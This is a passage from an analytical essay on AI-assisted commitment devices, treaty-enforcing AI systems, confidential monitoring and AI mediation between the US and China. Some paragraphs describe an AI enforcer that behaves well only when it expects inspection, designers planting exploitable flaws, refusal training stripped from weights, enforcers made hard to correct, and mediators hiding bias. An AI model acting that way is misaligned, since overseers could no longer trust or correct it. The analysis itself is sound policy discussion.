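Patell and Guest work out three such devices in more detail. The simplest is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps or destroys it if the US breaks its word. They prefer computer chips to money, because a sum that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and because the US could behave well until it got the money back. The US would house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it kept the agreement. An aggressive US might try to recapture them, but it would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time, before the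 host could destroy the chips.

Forethought also considers "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon has to detect whether an attack is happening, even though its owner might fake one to unlock it and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace is a simpler case, since it only has to determine its location. With either design, the constrained weapons would have to make up most of the arsenal, or the rival would still worry about the rest.

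Finally, an automatic mechanism could cut the power to key military data centres whenever it detects an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked in a similar way, because a complaint of serious non-compliance would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The danger is that a rival could forge evidence of a strike to switch off American defences, and then attack.

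A government could undermine all three devices by building new AI systems or weapons that they don't cover. Patell and Guest suggest that the punishment could extend to attempts to do this, but someone would still have to detect them. They acknowledge that the US is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. The chips held abroad look the most practical of the three, because the penalty grows with the number of chips and a host can count them without understanding any AI system's motives.

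### An enforcer that both sides build

The two powers could jointly create an enforcer stronger than either of them, instead of binding themselves separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention "treaty bots", AI systems that would verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties. In the later paper, Moorhouse imagines the US and China jointly building an impartial military run by AI systems that are bound to uphold the deal and keep order.

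No human institution has managed to make agreements between rival powers binding. A world police force strong enough to restrain the great powers would be an extremely valuable target for capture, and its officers would have their own loyalties. Moorhouse suggests that an AI enforcer could avoid these problems, because the two sides would design it together and its motives could in principle be "tamper-proof and easy to verify".

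The claim that this is "easy" is doubtful, because researchers can't reliably read an AI system's motives from its internal workings and depend heavily on watching how it behaves. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time when the AI Security Institute tested it. An enforcer that behaved well because it expected an inspection might behave differently once it controlled an army.

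If the two sides design the system together, neither has to hide the enforcer's code from the other, but each team also gets a chance to plant a flaw that only it knows how to exploit. Passing an inspection once isn't enough. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The enforcer will also need replacing as technology improves. Its makers could have it refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantees, but they would then be deliberately making it hard to correct, even if they had built mistakes into it.

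The best reply is that an agreement needs only enough verification to make it better than the alternative, which might be very little. In Moorhouse's example, the race at even odds is worth 2 to each power and the split is worth 3.7, so a power would still prefer the deal if it thought the enforcer had a 45 per cent chance of failing and leaving it with almost nothing.

That figure is a reason for alarm as much as for hope. Two frightened governments could rationally hand their weapons to a machine that is only slightly more likely than not to be trustworthy, and every other country would share the danger without having had a say. Verification that satisfies the signatories may fall far short of what other countries would need.

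A similar dispute arose in the comments on a forum post announcing the paper. One reader wanted the US and China to build a joint superintelligence that would pursue the good of all, which would also solve the enforcement problem. Another replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate on superintelligence at all, they should agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely. The second reader has the stronger argument for now. An enforcer able to restrain two superpowers would need to be extremely capable, so building one early means taking the risk that a slowdown is supposed to avoid.

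Merging some functions of the two states would require less trust in a single machine. Moorhouse cites the European Union, whose members gradually combined their trade and competition policies, and in many cases their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Similarly, the US and China could jointly run the most advanced AI projects. But Europe's integration took decades and began among countries that were already allies or dependent on the same ally.

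Moorhouse is "fairly unsure" whether a resource-sharing deal is possible but "more hopeful than not". He expects the mechanisms to work best in combination, though leaders may find them too strange to rely on. Patell and Guest take a similar view of American restraint. They think it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain America would become dominant and had bad intentions, but considerably easier to reassure one that was realistically uncertain about both. The promise might also have to last only until the rival caught up. Moorhouse's optimism seems reasonable for modest promises that the parties can check by counting objects, but it is much harder to justify for an all-powerful enforcer.

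### The same devices can enforce threats

A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. In Moorhouse's example, when two powers have even odds of winning a race, each would prefer any share above 1 per cent to racing. One government could therefore irrevocably commit itself to racing unless it received 98 per cent. That would leave its rival with 200 units, twice what the race is worth to it, so the rival would do best to give in. But if the rival had made the same commitment a moment earlier, both would have to race, though neither wanted to.

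Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that commitment tools could start a race to extort opponents by credibly threatening harm. Extortion with weapons of mass destruction currently favours the reckless because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, a group that represents many people and values their lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them. An irrevocable commitment would remove that restraint, because a cautious government could hand the decision to a machine built to carry out the threat.

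A government that is able to make permanent promises can also become a target for rivals who want to extract them. Patell and Guest therefore want researchers to concentrate on mechanisms that suit only reasonable promises, such as respecting other countries' sovereignty. A missile that disables itself over foreign territory fits this description well, but a general-purpose machine that enforces any promise its owner enters does not.

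The other danger is lock-in, where a choice becomes so hard to reverse that it binds people who later regret it. MacAskill and Moorhouse welcome AI that helps rivals cooperate, but also list commitment technology among the ways values could become permanent. They warn that agreements could persist indefinitely "even if both parties came to regret them". Human institutions change partly because their members die, retire or lose faith, whereas a state could keep copying the same AI enforcer forever.

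A deal might be bad even if both signatories continue to like it. If the US and China divide 10,000 units between them, they leave nothing for other countries. Moorhouse still prefers this to a single winner, because people could compare the two systems and would have some chance of escape. But comparing the deal only with a single winner makes it look better than it is, since a treaty that will last for centuries should also be judged against the fairer treaties that a few more years of thought might produce.

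### Limiting what a deal can lock in

Expiry dates are the safeguard most clearly suited to states. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill argues that major new institutions for governing AI should explicitly lapse unless their members reauthorise them. His model is Intelsat, the American-led international project that began under interim agreements and built the first global communications satellite network. However, an expiry date makes members compete again for a stronger position at renewal.

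Moorhouse designed most of his other safeguards for private deals. In one example, a cautious person gives up part of a possible fortune from space resources in return for a guaranteed minimum. Such people may not understand what they are signing away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation, quickly sold theirs for trivial sums. Moorhouse therefore suggests letting people make these deals only if they can show they understand them.

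He would also let the parties agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model judged that it had been unwise given what they knew at the time. The model would have to distinguish a foolish bet from a reasonable one that lost. This clause would be dangerous between states, because the side that was winning would have a strong incentive to influence the model or dispute its judgement.

Moorhouse's proposed cap on stakes could transfer much better to rival powers. For individuals, he suggests letting nobody commit more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. Suppose the US and China adopted the same limit. The winner would hand over a tenth of its 10,000 units, keeping 9,000 and leaving the loser with about 1,000. By Moorhouse's measure, this would raise the value of the even gamble from 100 guaranteed units to about 3,000, which is more than half of what a full split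 offers.

The winner would also gain much less by cheating, 1,000 units rather than 5,000. No device could force a country that already dominated the world to hand anything over, but it might hand over a tenth, though never half, to protect its reputation or satisfy its own citizens. The figures depend on both powers caring about orders of magnitude, as Moorhouse assumes. If they do, a small promise made early would provide much of the insurance of a promise to share half, and would be much easier to enforce and less likely to be regretted.

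## Who would adopt the tools, and who could misuse them

Even modest promises between rivals require someone to build tools for checking them, and governments willing to use those tools. Businesses are easier to win as customers, because the tools would save them money by making bargaining faster and cheaper. Forethought thinks they might also pay an AI matchmaker to find them a trading partner, as they pay brokers today. Governments and the public have less incentive to adopt the tools, although many of the largest benefits depend on their doing so. Forethought expects diplomacy to lag behind business, and worries that coordination within and between societies will lag too.

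Cost partly determines who would adopt the tools. In Forethought's sketch of fast facilitation, an AI system privately interviews each member of a group of 3 to 300 people, maps their disagreements and revises a proposal until it has broad support. Each interview adds to the computing cost. A company can easily pay for interviews with ten board members, but nobody has an obvious reason to pay for interviews with ten million citizens.

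Confidential monitoring has a different funding problem. Suppose a system costs $500 million to develop, and the two AI companies that would use it gain $200 million each, while the public gains billions from a safer AI race. Even together, the companies would gain less than the system costs, so they won't build it. Forethought therefore sees a stronger case for philanthropic and government funding for confidential monitoring, and for tools that let citizens check on their institutions.

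### Why officials would hesitate

An AI adjudicator has to be neutral, and people have to believe it is. Forethought thinks parties will need a lot of confidence in a system before they let it bind them on anything important. Because that confidence could take a long time to build, Forethought wants developers to start early and work in the open.

A favourable ruling also does little good if the loser can ignore it. Either courts must recognise the ruling, or the contract must be enforced automatically with money deposited in advance. Forethought is unsure how hard it will be to get courts to recognise these rulings. Parties may already be able to write clauses that courts would uphold, but they will hesitate to rely on one until a court has upheld one.

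In early 2025 many officials couldn't use leading AI models at work, but that is now a weaker explanation for slow adoption. That August, for instance, the US government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT for $1 each. But letting officials share the country's negotiating position with an AI mediator that China also trusts would be a much bigger step than letting them use an American chatbot for office work.

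Tools for public oversight may need new laws, and the institutions under oversight may resist. Forethought suggests starting with overseers who already have legal access. An American inspector general, who audits a government department from the inside, could use AI to check whether the department had good grounds for withholding documents from the public. The documents would stay on the inspector general's own secure system.

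Leaders have the most to lose from a tool that binds them. A Forethought article on safeguards for autonomous militaries argues that adoption depends on how much a safeguard limits the people who must approve it, how predictable the limits are, and how much it weakens the force. Cryptographic checks that an order is genuine do well on these criteria, and nuclear forces already use them. A rule requiring a second person's consent does badly on the same criteria. An American president can order a nuclear first strike alone, and opponents have defeated every attempt to require independent approval.

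That record is more discouraging for commitment devices than for monitoring. Commitment devices would also stop leaders from doing something they may one day want to do, whereas monitoring exposes a breach without preventing it. Legislatures might also insist on some limits, because one person in command of an army of machines could use it against them.

### From small disputes to treaties

Forethought would start with disputes where failure would do little harm. A developer could build a bot for informal disputes and try it on an organisation's internal disagreements. The developer could then work with or buy an online marketplace or arbitration firm, and gradually automate more of its work. Disputes that happen entirely online are the easiest, because resolving them doesn't require working out whose account of a physical event is true.

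Commercial arbitration has already moved some way in this direction. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The AI drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it takes effect. This avoids several of the barriers above, since the AI doesn't have to judge witnesses and the courts get an award that a person has approved. But because of the human review, the service doesn't yet test whether people will accept a ruling made by AI alone.

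Success in such cases would only partly carry over to states. Lawyers would learn how to word the clauses, developers would learn where the systems go wrong, and cautious officials could cite a precedent. The record on tampering would carry over least. If an AI arbitrator decided 1,000 construction cases and nobody managed to corrupt one, a statistician could be fairly confident that the rate of successful tampering was below about 0.3 per cent for cases of that kind. But few builders would spend millions of dollars on rigging a construction dispute, whereas a government might spend far more than that on rigging a treaty.

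Companies also accept rulings they dislike partly because courts can enforce them. Claims by foreign investors against governments might be a useful intermediate step, since human arbitrators already decide them and they are mostly about money.

### What the US and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing are still a long way from using an AI mediator. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the US in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

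In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Just before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

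At the Shenzhen summit, Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). But Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

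These announcements don't limit how fast either country develops AI. The military promise conflicts with some of the bolder ideas from Forethought's researchers. Taken literally, it would rule out a weapon that retaliates automatically when somebody breaks a treaty, and it would be hard to reconcile with an army run by AI systems. The exchange of testing methods looks like a better place to start using the tools. If the two sides agreed on how to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, they could later have an auditor run the test on each country's models and report only the result.

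### Whether the leader can afford restraint

In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), by Avi Parrack, challenges the idea that guardrails and leadership conflict. By pacing, Parrack means deliberately running frontier AI research below full speed, for instance by capping the computing power companies use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. He argues that America's research lead is only a few months, and that its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

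Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally capable. The speed-up is roughly the square root of the ratio of their computing power. By the same rule, the American company could cut its research computing to twice its rival's, still move about 1.4 times as fast, and use the freed computing power for safety and security.

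The US would also keep a large advantage in using AI. If China's computing power is counted as 1 unit, America's is 9. If China spent half a unit on research and the US matched it, the US would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, giving the US 17 times as much computing power for running AI workers in the economy and the armed forces.

Pacing might not slow the US much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise let China take much of the lead overnight. The main risk, according to Parrack's abstract, is that two things go wrong at once, such as the US slowing down while its export controls fail.

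If these figures are right, the US can safely exercise restraint, but its leaders may still refuse to. Relying on the lead in chips for that safety would also make a treaty harder to reach, because it gives the US a reason to keep the export controls that China disputes. Anthropic similarly argues that the US is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it defends its computing advantage, although tighter controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. China has less reason to sign an agreement that preserves a nine-to-one disadvantage. But if the US can safely slow down alone, it doesn't need China's agreement and could start before any of Forethought's tools are ready.

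### Cartels, plotters and the rich

Companies that fix prices have trouble trusting each other, because each can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. Confidential monitoring would help them as much as it would help states. An AI auditor could read every company's invoices, report only whether anyone had cheated, and delete the evidence a regulator would want. Forethought worries in particular that AI companies could collude against the rest of society. Regulators might struggle to tell such collusion from a safety agreement, since agreeing to slow AI development also restricts competition.

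Coup plotters also have to find each other. An officer who would join only if fifty others did can't safely ask them, but a discreet mediator could. The same mediator could help officers organise to refuse an illegal order. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for human accomplices, because leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. If so, coordination tools would add most to the danger while plotters still need people.

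Wealthy users could also get the best tools first, since negotiation and arbitration may need a lot of computing power. Anthropic's market experiment suggests that people with a weaker negotiator may not notice what they are losing. Access matters just as much for charter tech, because a legislature could use it to repair weaknesses in a constitution, while a faction with sole access could exploit them.

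Forethought hasn't resolved a privacy dilemma in its proposal for AI matchmaking. If data about what people want is widely available, companies and governments can use it to spy on them, but if it is completely private, criminals can use the service to find accomplices.

### How well Forethought's defence holds up

Forethought replies that the benefits are very large, and that better coordination would help people organise against cartels and coups. It also notes that small groups with clear shared interests often organise more easily than large, scattered ones, which suggests that easier coordination could help the public more than it helps conspirators. But this depends on who gets the tools first. A dozen executives may be able to buy a good AI mediator years before anyone builds one for millions of consumers, which would give the executives an advantage in the meantime.

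Forethought also considers it close to inevitable that somebody will build these tools, probably with less thought for the risks if careful people stay away. This argument is convincing for business negotiation tools but much less so for confidential monitoring, which Forethought doubts the market alone will produce. A donor who brings a monitoring tool forward by five years is partly responsible for the misuse during those years, and needs a better justification than that somebody would have built it eventually.

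Forethought thinks some applications are robustly good, such as transparent facilitation and widely available charter tech. That seems right, but these applications do little to help two companies or states with secrets to protect. The tools that matter most between rivals depend on confidentiality, which also makes them useful to a cartel.

A project counts as "defense-favoured" only if it works out how its tool could do harm and chooses a design accordingly. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which designs are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. It published the sketches partly to encourage such analysis. One plausible test is whether a tool protects the parties' data without hiding their agreement. An auditor that had to publish the questions it answers, such as whether a company exceeded a training limit, would suit a safety treaty but be useless for fixing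 prices.

### Shared failures and the mediator's owner

A reader of the sketches warned that tools built on the same models could share blind spots and favouritism, which would make a second opinion much less useful. Suppose five AI systems judge a dispute and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they all make the same errors, which is no better than using one system. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which should help here too. But different companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train on the output of a rival's model, so the real error rate would probably fall between these two figures.

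The same reader mentioned in passing that AI companies could gain a lot of power. Whoever runs a mediator can learn the least each side would secretly accept, and can choose among the deals that both would take. In Moorhouse's example of two evenly matched powers, each would accept anything above 100 of the 10,000 units. A biased mediator could propose 7,000 for one and 3,000 for the other. Both would still prefer this to racing, and neither could tell from the proposal alone that the mediator was biased.

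The conflict of interest is worse in a slowdown deal between AI companies, because the most capable mediator available may be a model made by one of them. Forethought suggests that mediators for high-stakes talks might be cryptographically secure and have transparent code. That would help prevent eavesdropping, but not favouritism hidden in the model's weights. Each side could instead choose its own mediator, with both mediators having to approve any deal. Neither mediator's owner would then have sole control, but the parties would lose some good deals because the mediators disagreed.
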